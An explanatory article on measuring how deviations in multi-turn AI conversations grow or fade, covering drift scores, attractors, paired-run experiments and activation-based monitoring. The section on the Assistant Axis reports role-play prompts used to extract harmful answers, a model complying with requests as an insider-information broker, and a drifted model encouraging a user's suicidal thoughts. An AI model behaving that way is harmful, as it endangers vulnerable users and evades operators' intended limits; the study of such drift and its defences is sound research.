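# Measuring whether deviations in AI conversations grow or fade over many turns

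## What it means for a deviation to grow or fade

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot uses such a model to answer a user, while an agent uses one to carry out a task, with software that executes the model's commands and returns the results. Both work in turns, each consisting of one reply by the model and the message or command result it answers. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

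One odd reply can affect later ones because the model reads the earlier turns before writing each new reply. Say a company tells its support bot to stay formal, and the bot makes a joke at turn 5. The bot may go straight back to its formal tone, it may keep joking at about the same rate, or each joke may make the next one more likely until the formality is gone. To find out which happens, and how fast, researchers give each turn a drift score, which measures how far the model has deviated from what it would otherwise have done, or from what its operator wanted.

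### The conversation as a loop

The context is all the text the model can read when it writes a reply: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. The model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every candidate token, then the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. That token joins the context before the next draw. The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature, T, before converting them, so a higher T makes the draw more random. If two candidates differ by 2 in score, the software picks the higher-scoring one in about 88% of the draws between them at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the top-scoring candidate approaches 100%.

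Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats this as a random dynamical system, which means a state plus a rule, with chance in it, for producing the next state. The state is the context. Over whole turns the loop looks like this:

reply(t) = a random draw from the model's distribution, given context(t)

context(t+1) = M(context(t), reply(t), next message or tool result)

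M is the memory rule, which decides what earlier text to keep, cut, summarise or replace. The simplest one appends everything.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. A deviation at turn 5 can therefore affect the reply at turn 20 only by changing the text in the context at turn 20, unless the agent has external memory, such as a file that it wrote at turn 5 and opens again later.

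The mathematics of such systems applies only partly here. An appending context keeps getting longer, so, as Farid points out, the loop never returns to an earlier state. Any claim that it settles down must therefore be about a summary of the state, such as a drift score. A drift score reduces what may be thousands of words to a single number, so two contexts with the same score can still develop differently.

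### A growth factor, worked through

The simplest useful rule for a drift score D is

D(t+1) = c + φD(t) + noise

Here c is the new deviation that each turn adds, φ is the growth factor (the share of a deviation that remains one turn later), and the noise averages zero. If c = 1 and the score starts at zero, the average score changes as follows.

| Turn | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
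| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 20 | 187 |

When φ = 0.5, each turn removes half of the current score and adds 1. These changes balance at a score of 2. This is the equilibrium level, the score around which a conversation settles if it neither keeps growing nor returns to zero. For φ between 0 and 1, it equals c/(1 − φ), where c is the amount added each turn. When φ = 1, nothing fades, so the contributions from every turn accumulate. When φ = 1.2, the existing score also grows by 20% each turn.

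If we add a deviation of 8 to a conversation that has settled at 2 with φ = 0.5, the score goes to 10, then 6, 4 and 3, while an undisturbed copy stays at 2. The excess over the copy is 8, 4, 2, 1. Both runs contain the constant c, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves excess(t+1) = φ × excess(t). The noise also cancels if both runs share the same random draws. Otherwise, it cancels only on average over many pairs of runs.

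The half-life of a fading deviation is the number of turns it takes to halve, ln(0.5)/ln(φ). That is one turn at φ = 0.5, about 3 turns at 0.8, and about 69 at 0.99. At φ = 1 the injected 8 stays at 8, and at φ = 1.2 it grows to 9.6, 11.5, and 13.8 over the next three turns. The factor φ can also be negative, as when a bot that has joked overcorrects into stiffness. At φ = −0.5 the excess runs 8, −4, 2, −1. The deviation still fades, as it does whenever the absolute value of φ is below 1.

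*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applies a recurrence of this family to real models. It defines the equilibrium as the score at which the expected change to the next turn is zero. The score is the KL divergence between the tested model's token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Over eight turns of increasingly contradictory instructions, the score of LLaMA-3.1-8B fluctuated around 17.5 and that of the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B around 15. These levels may not be due to drift alone, since two different models will usually assign different probabilities from the first turn.

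### A rising average is not a growing deviation

The toy rule shows that "the drift score rises as conversations get longer" and "deviations grow" are separate findings, although people often treat them as the same.

If φ stays at 0.5 but c rises by 0.1 every turn, perhaps because the work gets harder, the average score ends up climbing by 0.2 a turn without limit. An injected deviation of 8 still halves each turn, to 4, 2 and then 1. Someone who saw only the climbing average might well conclude, wrongly, that the model was building on its own mistakes.

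In the reverse case, c = 0 and φ = 1.2, and the score has a sign that shows, for example, whether the tone is warmer or colder than intended. The noise pushes the score equally often in each direction. If many conversations start at zero, their average score stays at zero however long they run, even though any single deviation grows by a fifth each turn. The growth would show only in the widening spread between conversations.

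Experiments have found something close to the first case. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths, one with twice as many steps as the other, and compared accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. A build-up of earlier errors is a poor explanation, because the shared steps come first in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seem to account for the largest part of the effect.

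*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) also gives a reason to expect the opposite mismatch. It describes a recurrence in which the chance of failure at each step equals a baseline plus a coefficient times the sum of the failure chances at all earlier steps. If the coefficient is positive and the baseline is constant, the chance of failure rises exponentially. If the baseline varies, the chance of failure may not rise even with a positive coefficient, because easy late steps can mask the effect of earlier errors. The paper presents the recurrence as a qualitative picture and does not fit values to it.

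Dongre and colleagues found that scores stayed level, which is good evidence that average drift stayed bounded in their settings. Level scores don't show whether a particular deviation would have faded. For that, they use a regression of each turn's change in score on the current score.

### Attractors, basins and the size of the push

Under the straight-line rule, the same share of a deviation survives each turn whether the deviation is 1 or 100. In real conversations, that share may depend on the deviation's size. Under the rule D(t+1) = D(t)²/10, for example, the share is D(t)/10, so deviations below 10 shrink and deviations above 10 grow. A deviation of 8 becomes 6.4, then 4.1, 1.7 and 0.3, while a deviation of 12 becomes 14.4, then 20.7 and 43. Even with accurate measurements, an experimenter who injected only deviations of 8 would report that the system recovers, and one who injected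 only deviations of 12 would report that deviations keep growing.

In this example, zero is an attractor, which is a pattern of behaviour that conversations settle into and return to after small disturbances. Its basin, the set of states that lead to it, is every score from 0 up to but not including 10.

The clearest example of an attractor in generated text is the repetition loop, where a model keeps repeating a phrase. Farid measured how two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, escape these loops. Whether a model escapes depends on the gap in score between the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring token, relative to the temperature. That gap widens as the loop continues and then levels off, so a perturbation that would break the loop early on can fail later.

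Researchers also use the word "attractor" more loosely. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and mapped the final replies as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each model's endpoints fell in their own region. For all eight models compared, the nearest other model's endpoints were farther away than the model's own spread, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.1 in squared distance. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like". The qualified term is about right because the debates show that conversations settle, but a separate test would be needed to show that they return after a disturbance.

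An attractor also belongs to the whole loop and not just to the model in it. In Tacheny (2025), *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, one model repeatedly paraphrased a text and its outputs converged on a stable meaning. When the instruction was to negate the text each time, the same model's outputs kept wandering. (These were finite runs, so a slow convergence could have gone unseen.)

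Whether a deviation lasts also depends on the size of the injection and on the memory rule, which sets how much earlier text the model sees. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text. When only the latest 12,000 characters were kept, about 36% of runs left their original cluster of outputs after a 400-token injection and were still outside it at the end. When the full history was kept, the figure was around 50% at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. A growth factor is therefore hard to interpret without the injection size and the memory rule.

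### Where the question came from

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues gave the name exposure bias to a mismatch between how language models are trained and how they are used. A model is trained to predict each word from genuine preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own words, which may contain kinds of errors it never met in training. They argued that mistakes therefore "will quickly accumulate".

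He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on text generators trained on Wikipedia. They had the models continue either genuine passages or passages the models had written themselves. Genuine beginnings improved quality scores by only about 1%, and the advantage didn't increase with the length of the beginning. Replacing 30% of the words in a beginning with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. When they shuffled the words instead, the quality loss shrank as the model kept writing, so the deviation they had introduced faded. They called this self-recovery. However, their models were small by today's standards and weren't responding to a user or working on a task.

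Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, calculated that if a model makes an average error of ε per token on genuine text, its total error over T tokens of its own text should lie between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε in the worst case. For GPT-2, the measured total grew almost with the square of the length. The toy rule reproduces both extremes, since its summed score grows in proportion to length at φ = 0.5 and with the square of length at φ = 1. Arora and colleagues' results conflict with those of He and colleagues on whether quality loss widens with length, but only He and colleagues planted a disturbance and tracked what happened to it.

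A better-known argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a model that gets each step right with probability p. Such a model gets all t steps right with probability p to the power t. At p = 0.99, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after 69 steps. This calculation assumes that p is constant, errors are independent and no error can be repaired. LeCun's own slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Independence means that an error at step 5 leaves the error rate at step 6 unchanged. Deviations therefore don't grow in this argument, and success falls with length because a single error anywhere counts as failure.

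Critics have challenged each assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which a run can go off track and come back. If e is the chance of leaving the track at each step and r the chance of returning, the share of runs off track follows the toy rule exactly, with c = e and φ = 1 − e − r. With e = 0.01 and no recovery, every run eventually goes off track, but with r = 0.19 the growth factor is 0.8 and the share off track settles at 5%. Recovery only helps if the task can still succeed after a detour. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at a few decision points, so success should fall more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse on repetitive tasks, where accuracy stayed near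 perfect up to some length and then collapsed faster than independent errors would allow. Sinha and colleagues drop the assumptions in their own experiments, where errors in a model's history made further errors more likely.

The word "half-life" has a second meaning in this literature, unrelated to how long a deviation lasts. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses it for the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time, on the hypothesis that the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of that work. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because new fits to the data suggested that agents fail less often per minute the further they get into a task. Zhao has since proved that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish this decline. If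 some tasks are harder per minute than others, the plot can show an apparent decline even when the failure rate within every task is constant or rising.

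## Scoring how far each turn has deviated

The toy rule assumes that we already have a drift score D. Researchers calculate such scores by comparing word probabilities, comparing the meanings of texts, asking another model for a rating, checking replies against fixed rules or known answers, asking the model the same questions at intervals, or measuring its internal activity. The same conversation can look stable on one score and drifting on another, so a growth factor applies only to the score used to calculate it.

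### Comparing word probabilities

KL divergence takes in two probability distributions over the same vocabulary and returns one number. If q is the tested model and p the reference, then

KL(q‖p) = sum over all words w of q(w) × ln(q(w)/p(w))

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "Certainly" and "Yo", and the support bot gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the reference gives them 99% and 1%, the score is

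0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

The next table keeps the bot fixed and changes only the reference.

| Reference's probability for "Yo" | KL(test‖reference) | KL(reference‖test) | JS divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.036 |

The score almost triples between the last two rows, although the bot behaves identically and the reference would hardly ever write "Yo" in either case. A word to which the reference gives almost no probability can therefore dominate the score. Swapping the two distributions mostly removes the effect, because the formula then weights each word by the reference's probability. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Dongre and colleagues report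 average KL(test‖reference) scores of 5.8 to 6.9 in simulated customer-service conversations, but average JS scores of only 0.21 to 0.25 for the same runs. Most of the KL score probably comes from words to which GPT-4.1 gave almost no probability.

If the full distributions are unavailable, a researcher can average ln(q/p) over the words the model wrote. This estimate is noisy for short replies. In the 1% row, "Certainly" gives −0.095 and "Yo" gives +2.30. Such single-sample values can be negative even though the true divergence never is (*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, 2025).

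Different models usually split text into different tokens, so their token probabilities can't be compared directly. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of "111+11=12". Llama 3 has a single token for "122", so once its context ends in the token "12" it never writes "2" next, whereas a model that writes one byte at a time would. A naive comparison would score this as a huge disagreement, even though both models may agree on the sum. For vocabularies built by the common byte-pair method, Phan and colleagues give an efficient exact conversion when one vocabulary is a subset of the other. For other pairs, they give an exact method that needs a lot of computation and a faster approximation.

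Companies that sell access to a model also tend to reveal probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, often 20, so the experimenter has to make up a probability for every other token. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) sets the logarithm of a missing probability to −10. If "Yo" were missing from the reference's list, it would then contribute 0.1 × (−2.3 + 10) = 0.77 to the score. With −20 instead, it would contribute 1.77, so the score would depend largely on the value the experimenter chose.

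It helps if the reference reveals the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) kept the top 500 exact values for four small open models and approximated the rest from their rank. The KL between the true and reconstructed distributions was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 when only the top 100 values were exact. But an outsider who estimates the probability at rank 3,000 this way doesn't know which token it belongs to, and KL(test‖reference) requires the probability of each specific token.

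Dongre and colleagues faced both problems when they compared LLaMA and Qwen models with GPT-4.1, and they don't explain how they handled either, so their absolute levels are hard to interpret.

Even a perfectly computed KL measures only how much two models disagree, and the disagreement may be an improvement. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model with the uncompressed original. Across all 28, higher KL went with worse benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero. For those 17, KL still tracked how often a version and the original differed in whether they solved a problem, but not which one solved it. The study tested compressed models rather than drifting conversations, but small drift scores are probably ambiguous in the same way.

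### What the reference is

Suppose the support bot was slightly too chatty in its first reply and has stayed exactly that chatty since. It deviates from the operator's instruction to be formal by the same amount at every turn, but it doesn't deviate from its own first turn at all. Its difference from a parallel run of the same conversation is also zero on average, because that run would be just as chatty. A score based on comparison with a stronger model mixes the chattiness with every other difference between the two models.

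An operator would naturally score each turn against the original goal, but this counts a customer's reasonable request for plainer language as a deviation. Scoring against the first turn has the same problem and also makes any mistake in that turn part of the standard.

The tested model's deviations can influence even a stronger reference model. Dongre and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the original goal and the whole conversation so far, including the tested model's replies. If those replies contain ten jokes, GPT-4.1 may well give an eleventh joke a fair probability, and the deviation score would then fall even though the tested model stopped being formal long ago. Giving the reference model a history without the deviations avoids this, but then the two models are continuing different conversations.

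Only the parallel run isolates the effect of one deviation, because both runs share the model, the task and every turn before the injection. It also removes the vocabulary problem, since the same model serves as test and reference. With an open model, a researcher can feed in the same reply after each history and compare all the model's probabilities at each token.

### Scores from the text alone

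An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. This distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The method uses only text, so it works for any model.

Distance from the start of a conversation is an imperfect measure of deviation, because healthy conversations also move away from where they began. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) measured each turn's distance from the first two turns in dialogues with inserted noise turns. Noise turns averaged 0.88, but ordinary turns already averaged 0.70. A random noise turn scored higher than a random ordinary one 83% of the time. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 0.80 would wrongly flag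 about 27% of ordinary turns and miss about 22% of noise turns.

Counting shared words is even cruder. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses such counts but warns that they can flag harmless paraphrase. For example, "Refunds take 30 days" shares three of its four words with "Refunds take 90 days", which contradicts it, but none with "You'll have your money back within a month", which means roughly the same thing.

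A judge model can allow for a change of subject because it reads the instructions and the conversation along with the reply it rates. Dongre and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rate simulated customers from 1 to 5 on whether they kept to their profile, their goal and the context. But the rating depends on the judge. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots rate the same political items repeatedly over about a month. Most models' ratings of presidential actions differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, while same-day ratings from different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Mistral's ratings eventually differed from its earlier ones by about 1.0 point, mostly because of a single change to its system. A researcher who switches judges partway through, or whose judge is updated, could mistake the resulting change in ratings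 for drift in the tested model.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. They should stay the same across two parallel runs scored at the same turn, but they may change between turn 2 and turn 20 of one conversation because the judge reads a much longer transcript by turn 20.

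A program can check some rules without a judge by counting bullet points or words, running a piece of code, or comparing an answer with the correct one. In one of Dongre and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words and wrote 170, then 160. A pass-or-fail check records two failures, while the number of excess words (40, then 30) shows a small improvement. These checks are repeatable and take little compute, but they catch only the deviations that someone thought to write a rule for.

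Asking the same probe question at different points in a conversation holds the subject constant. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) asks a model playing a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation starts, then again during it. The score is the distance between the embeddings of the two answers. Asking a probe in the conversation itself would change the context, so it is better to ask it in a copy of the conversation.

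The measured drift depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a scripted conversation about chakras into the context of Gemma 3 27B, as if the model had taken part in it. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions, so testing with the general questions alone would have shown little drift.

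### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to some trait, then measure how far each reply lies along it, which is called the reply's projection. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for the helpful character that companies train their chatbots to play.

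They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost. With five versions of the instructions per role, that made 1,200 replies for each. A judge model sorted the replies into full, partial and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the replies with no role-play and averaged the activations of the full and partial ones separately, so a single role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They also averaged the replies each model gave as itself. Then

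Assistant Axis = average of the default replies − average of the fully played roles

A high projection means that the model's activations resemble those of its default character. As a check, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the default replies. This direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and was close to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the layer they used). Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end also made the models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories, so the axis influences behaviour.

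Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in conversations designed to measure drift, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding conversations stayed near the Assistant end throughout. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI drifted away from it in all three models tested, whichever model played the user. Writing conversations mostly stayed close, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. When the measurement used the direction found from the roles alone, some writing conversations began further from the Assistant end and then moved back towards it.

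Falling projections don't show that earlier drift causes more drift. The text of the latest user message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. In the toy rule, that would mean a small φ and a c that varies with what the user writes. The regressions don't establish this, because neither used the previous position as a predictor, and the users' messages were responses to the model.

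In one example, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and its projection dropped, but it returned to the normal range after the user had asked for enough ordinary explanations. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

The stabilising intervention, activation capping, puts a floor under the projection:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

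Here h is the activation, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the floor. If τ is 10, the formula raises a projection of 7 by 3 and leaves a projection of 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. (Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, gives the drop as roughly 50% in its summary.) The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the measured drop may somewhat overstate the benefit. The evidence that capping also helps against gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations, including one in which the unmodified Llama had ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

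The projection measures distance from the default character better than it measures harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon give harmful answers more often. Across many roles, the projection after the first turn correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the second turn (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). A follow-up study, *Many Are My Names* (2026), builds a similar axis and explicitly treats it as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the only true Assistant direction.

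A more serious worry is that a direction may change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones when the context was empty. After a short game in which the user asked for opposite answers, false answers scored the way true ones had before. They then refitted the direction so that it still worked after this game, but a conversation about whether the model was conscious reversed the scores for questions on that subject, though not for general science questions. They didn't test the Assistant Axis. Capping kept working in long example conversations, which is mildly reassuring, but a change in the projection on any fixed axis could still mean either that the model has changed or that the axis now measures something different.

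### Choosing a score that fits the question

Suppose the support bot says at turn 3 that customers have 90 days to return a product, when they have 30, and repeats this in similar words from then on. The embedding distance from turn 3 stays near zero, even though the bot's answer fails a check against the correct one every time. In another conversation, the bot makes no mistakes, but the distance jumps when the customer switches from returns to delivery times. An embedding score would rank the second conversation as having deviated more than the first, although only the first contains an error.

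Different scoring methods can also give conflicting results within a single experiment. When Dongre and colleagues reminded their simulated customers of the goal, the judge's ratings of the two smaller models rose by 16% and 18%, while embedding similarity to the reference fell slightly. Kaplan found a wider gap in a small reasoning model trained further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the share of harmful advice rose, readings of the model's activations moved steadily, but its answers barely changed until that share reached 90%. The answers also shifted steadily when the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

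Kaplan's study was about changes from training, but two of its precautions also apply to conversations. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much "drift" the score shows when there is none. The second is to score each trait separately. In an early run, an overall score across seven traits didn't move, although two of the traits had clearly shifted.

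Scores with a maximum value can also distort growth factors. If a deviation doubles each turn from 1 to 16 but the scale stops at 5, the recorded values are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, which looks like a conversation settling at an equilibrium. Five-point ratings and JS divergence both have maximum values, so a plateau near the top of either is weak evidence that a deviation has stopped growing.

| Question | Suitable score | Reference |
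| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model still follow a definite rule? | A program that counts or tests | The original instruction |
| Does it still get the facts right? | Probes with known answers, including some on the conversation's own subject | The correct answers |
| Has its tone or character changed? | The same probes at each turn, rated by one fixed judge | Answers from before the conversation |
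| Has an injected deviation survived? | A score that clearly registers the injection, or KL if the model is open | A parallel run without it |
| Has something changed inside the model that its replies don't yet show? | Activation projection, alongside a check on behaviour | The model's default replies |

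## Injecting a deviation and subtracting chance differences between runs

To find out whether a deviation lasts, an experimenter can add one on purpose and compare the conversation with a parallel run that never had it. But two runs of the same conversation also come apart when nobody adds anything, because the model samples its words at random. The experiment therefore needs a second kind of pair, in which neither run contains an injection:

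1. Run a conversation up to turn k and save everything the model can read, including any files it can reopen later.
2. Make three copies, A, B and Z.
3. Put the injection into Z and leave A and B as they are.
4. Continue all three for the same number of turns, with separate random draws.
5. At each later turn, measure the difference between Z and A, and the difference between B and A.
6. Repeat this with many conversations, then subtract the average B–A difference from the average Z–A difference.

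The B–A difference measures chance divergence. Suppose the injection is a joke by the support bot at turn 5. At turn 15, exactly one of the two bots is joking in 50 of 100 Z–A pairs and in 35 of 100 B–A pairs. Subtracting the chance divergence leaves a difference of 15 percentage points that the injected joke explains.

The subtraction is necessary because most of these measures can't be negative. Suppose each run's drift score is 1 or 3 with equal probability. As the experimenter collects more pairs of runs, the signed differences average out to zero, but the absolute differences still average 1. Embedding distances and verdicts of "same" or "different" behave like absolute differences, so collecting more pairs doesn't remove the effect of chance.

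The experimenter also has to choose how to produce the user's messages. If every copy replays the same messages, the user can't react to the joke, so it can't spread through the user's replies. If another model plays the user, it can react, but its sampling adds to the chance differences between runs.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Software draws random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so two runs with the same seed get the same draws. Giving A and Z the same seed might therefore seem to make B unnecessary.

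Suppose the bot's next word is "Certainly" with probability 90% and "Yo" with probability 10%. Two runs with separate random draws pick the same word 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If a reply contains ten such choices, both runs write the same reply only about 14% of the time. With a shared seed, both runs use the same draws and write the same reply every time. If an injection changes one run's probabilities to 85% and 15%, a shared draw still gives both runs the same word 95% of the time.

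This works only until the first different word. After that, the contexts differ in ways that may have nothing to do with the joke, and if one reply is longer than the other, the runs no longer use the same random numbers at the same points in the conversation. The two runs can then diverge much as runs with different seeds do. An A–B pair with a shared seed would stay identical throughout, so its difference would be zero, and subtracting it would leave all of that divergence counted as an effect of the injection.

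Greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, has the same flaw. It also isn't fully repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that greedy runs of the same prompt can differ because of limited numerical precision. It also notes that changes in the order of computation can affect random draws even when the seed is fixed. On a shared server, a user's output can also depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains.

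An experimenter who must use greedy decoding can replace B with a placebo, a copy that receives harmless text of the same length at the same turn. This comparison shows how far the runs separate when any text at all is added.

### From a hidden disturbance to a different text

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how two greedy runs separate. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model twice on the same prompt text, adding a very small amount of random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the second run.

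At first, both runs in a pair chose the same tokens. The noise was visible only in the model's activations, where the distance between the runs sometimes shrank. Eventually the noise made one run choose a different token at a point where the top candidates were almost equally likely. That token entered the context and affected every later choice, so the runs separated quickly. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern.

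A disturbance can therefore persist for a long time without changing the text, and a text-based drift score will be zero until the first token changes. Jaca and colleagues suggest measuring how many tokens pass before that happens.

They also limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the noise couldn't spread and the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. At intermediate sizes, the disturbed prompt could leave the window before any token had changed, and the runs then stayed identical. With large windows, the runs did separate, but later than with very small ones. These results come from one small model without sampling. If tokens were sampled with separate random draws, two runs would usually differ within a few uncertain words even without noise.

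### Kaplanski's experiment

Kaplanski used paired runs to study loops in which GPT-4o mini reads a text, writes about 600 characters, and reads the result, for 30 steps. In the main version, the model is told to continue the text, and each new passage is added to the end of the context. The text injected at step 15 is late output from another run of the same loop with a different kind of starting text, so it reads like a plausible passage from somewhere else. The experiment used 50 starting texts in five families (philosophical, practical, creative, reflective and emotional), with four runs of each, for a total of 200 runs per injection size.

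Unlike in the procedure above, each run begins from the starting text rather than from a copy saved at step 15, so A, B and Z have already had 15 steps to diverge before the injection. Copying at the injection point would probably give a lower chance divergence.

To compare runs, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the context at each step and grouped the embeddings into 12 clusters as proxies for basins, then counted several outcomes.

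| Outcome | Did the run change cluster at the injection? | Where is it at the last step? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ended elsewhere | Not required | In a different cluster from its control |
| Left the starting basin for good | Yes | In any cluster except the one it was in before the injection |
| Stayed in the new basin | Yes | In the cluster it jumped to |

"For good" is too strong, since a run could go back and leave again before the last step. The net effect is the share of runs that ended elsewhere minus the chance divergence, which was 34.7%.

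| Injected tokens | Ended elsewhere | Net effect, in points | Stayed in the new basin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 42% | 7 | 4% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 | 16% |

Half the runs end elsewhere when the injected deviation is roughly two sentences long (36, 41 or 52 tokens, depending on the fitting method). Subtracting the chance differences measured in the control pairs leaves an effect of 16 percentage points at 50 tokens, so it would be wrong to report that two sentences redirect half of all runs.

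Because 35% of pairs differ even without an injection, the net effect cannot exceed 65 points, so Kaplanski's test of whether it reaches 50 is demanding. At 400 tokens, the injection separated about half of the pairs that would otherwise have matched (32 of 65), a substantial effect.

Raw figures can be misleading, as in another version of the loop where the model plays both a curious user and a helpful assistant, and the injection is off-topic text. With a 5-token injection, 62% of conversations ended somewhere different from the run without it. The figure was 70% with 20 tokens and 58% with 400. These percentages include chance differences between runs. Since 400 tokens had no greater effect than 5, the most likely explanation is that most of these conversations would have diverged without any injection.

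The chance divergence also has to be measured in the same experiment as the figure it corrects. In a smaller trial of the main loop, with 50 runs per condition, 24% of runs ended elsewhere after an off-topic paragraph and 18% after a string of random words. Both figures are below the 35% chance rate, but irrelevant text is unlikely to make two runs agree more often than chance would. The chance rate in that trial was therefore probably lower than 35%, perhaps because the clusters were different.

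### What the memory comparison shows

In the main loop, the model sees only the latest 12,000 characters. When Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history and injections of up to 3,000 tokens, more runs left the starting basin for good. At 400 tokens, 53% did, compared with a reported 36% with limited memory. Kaplanski's explanation is that the limited loop drops the injected text within 10 to 15 steps, and the model then drifts back to what it was doing before.

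The study's other numbers don't fit this explanation. With limited memory and 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. Of those, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 went back and 24 moved on to a third. So 56 of the 200 runs (28%) did not return to their original cluster. The reported 36% is higher than even the share of runs that changed cluster at all (34.5%).

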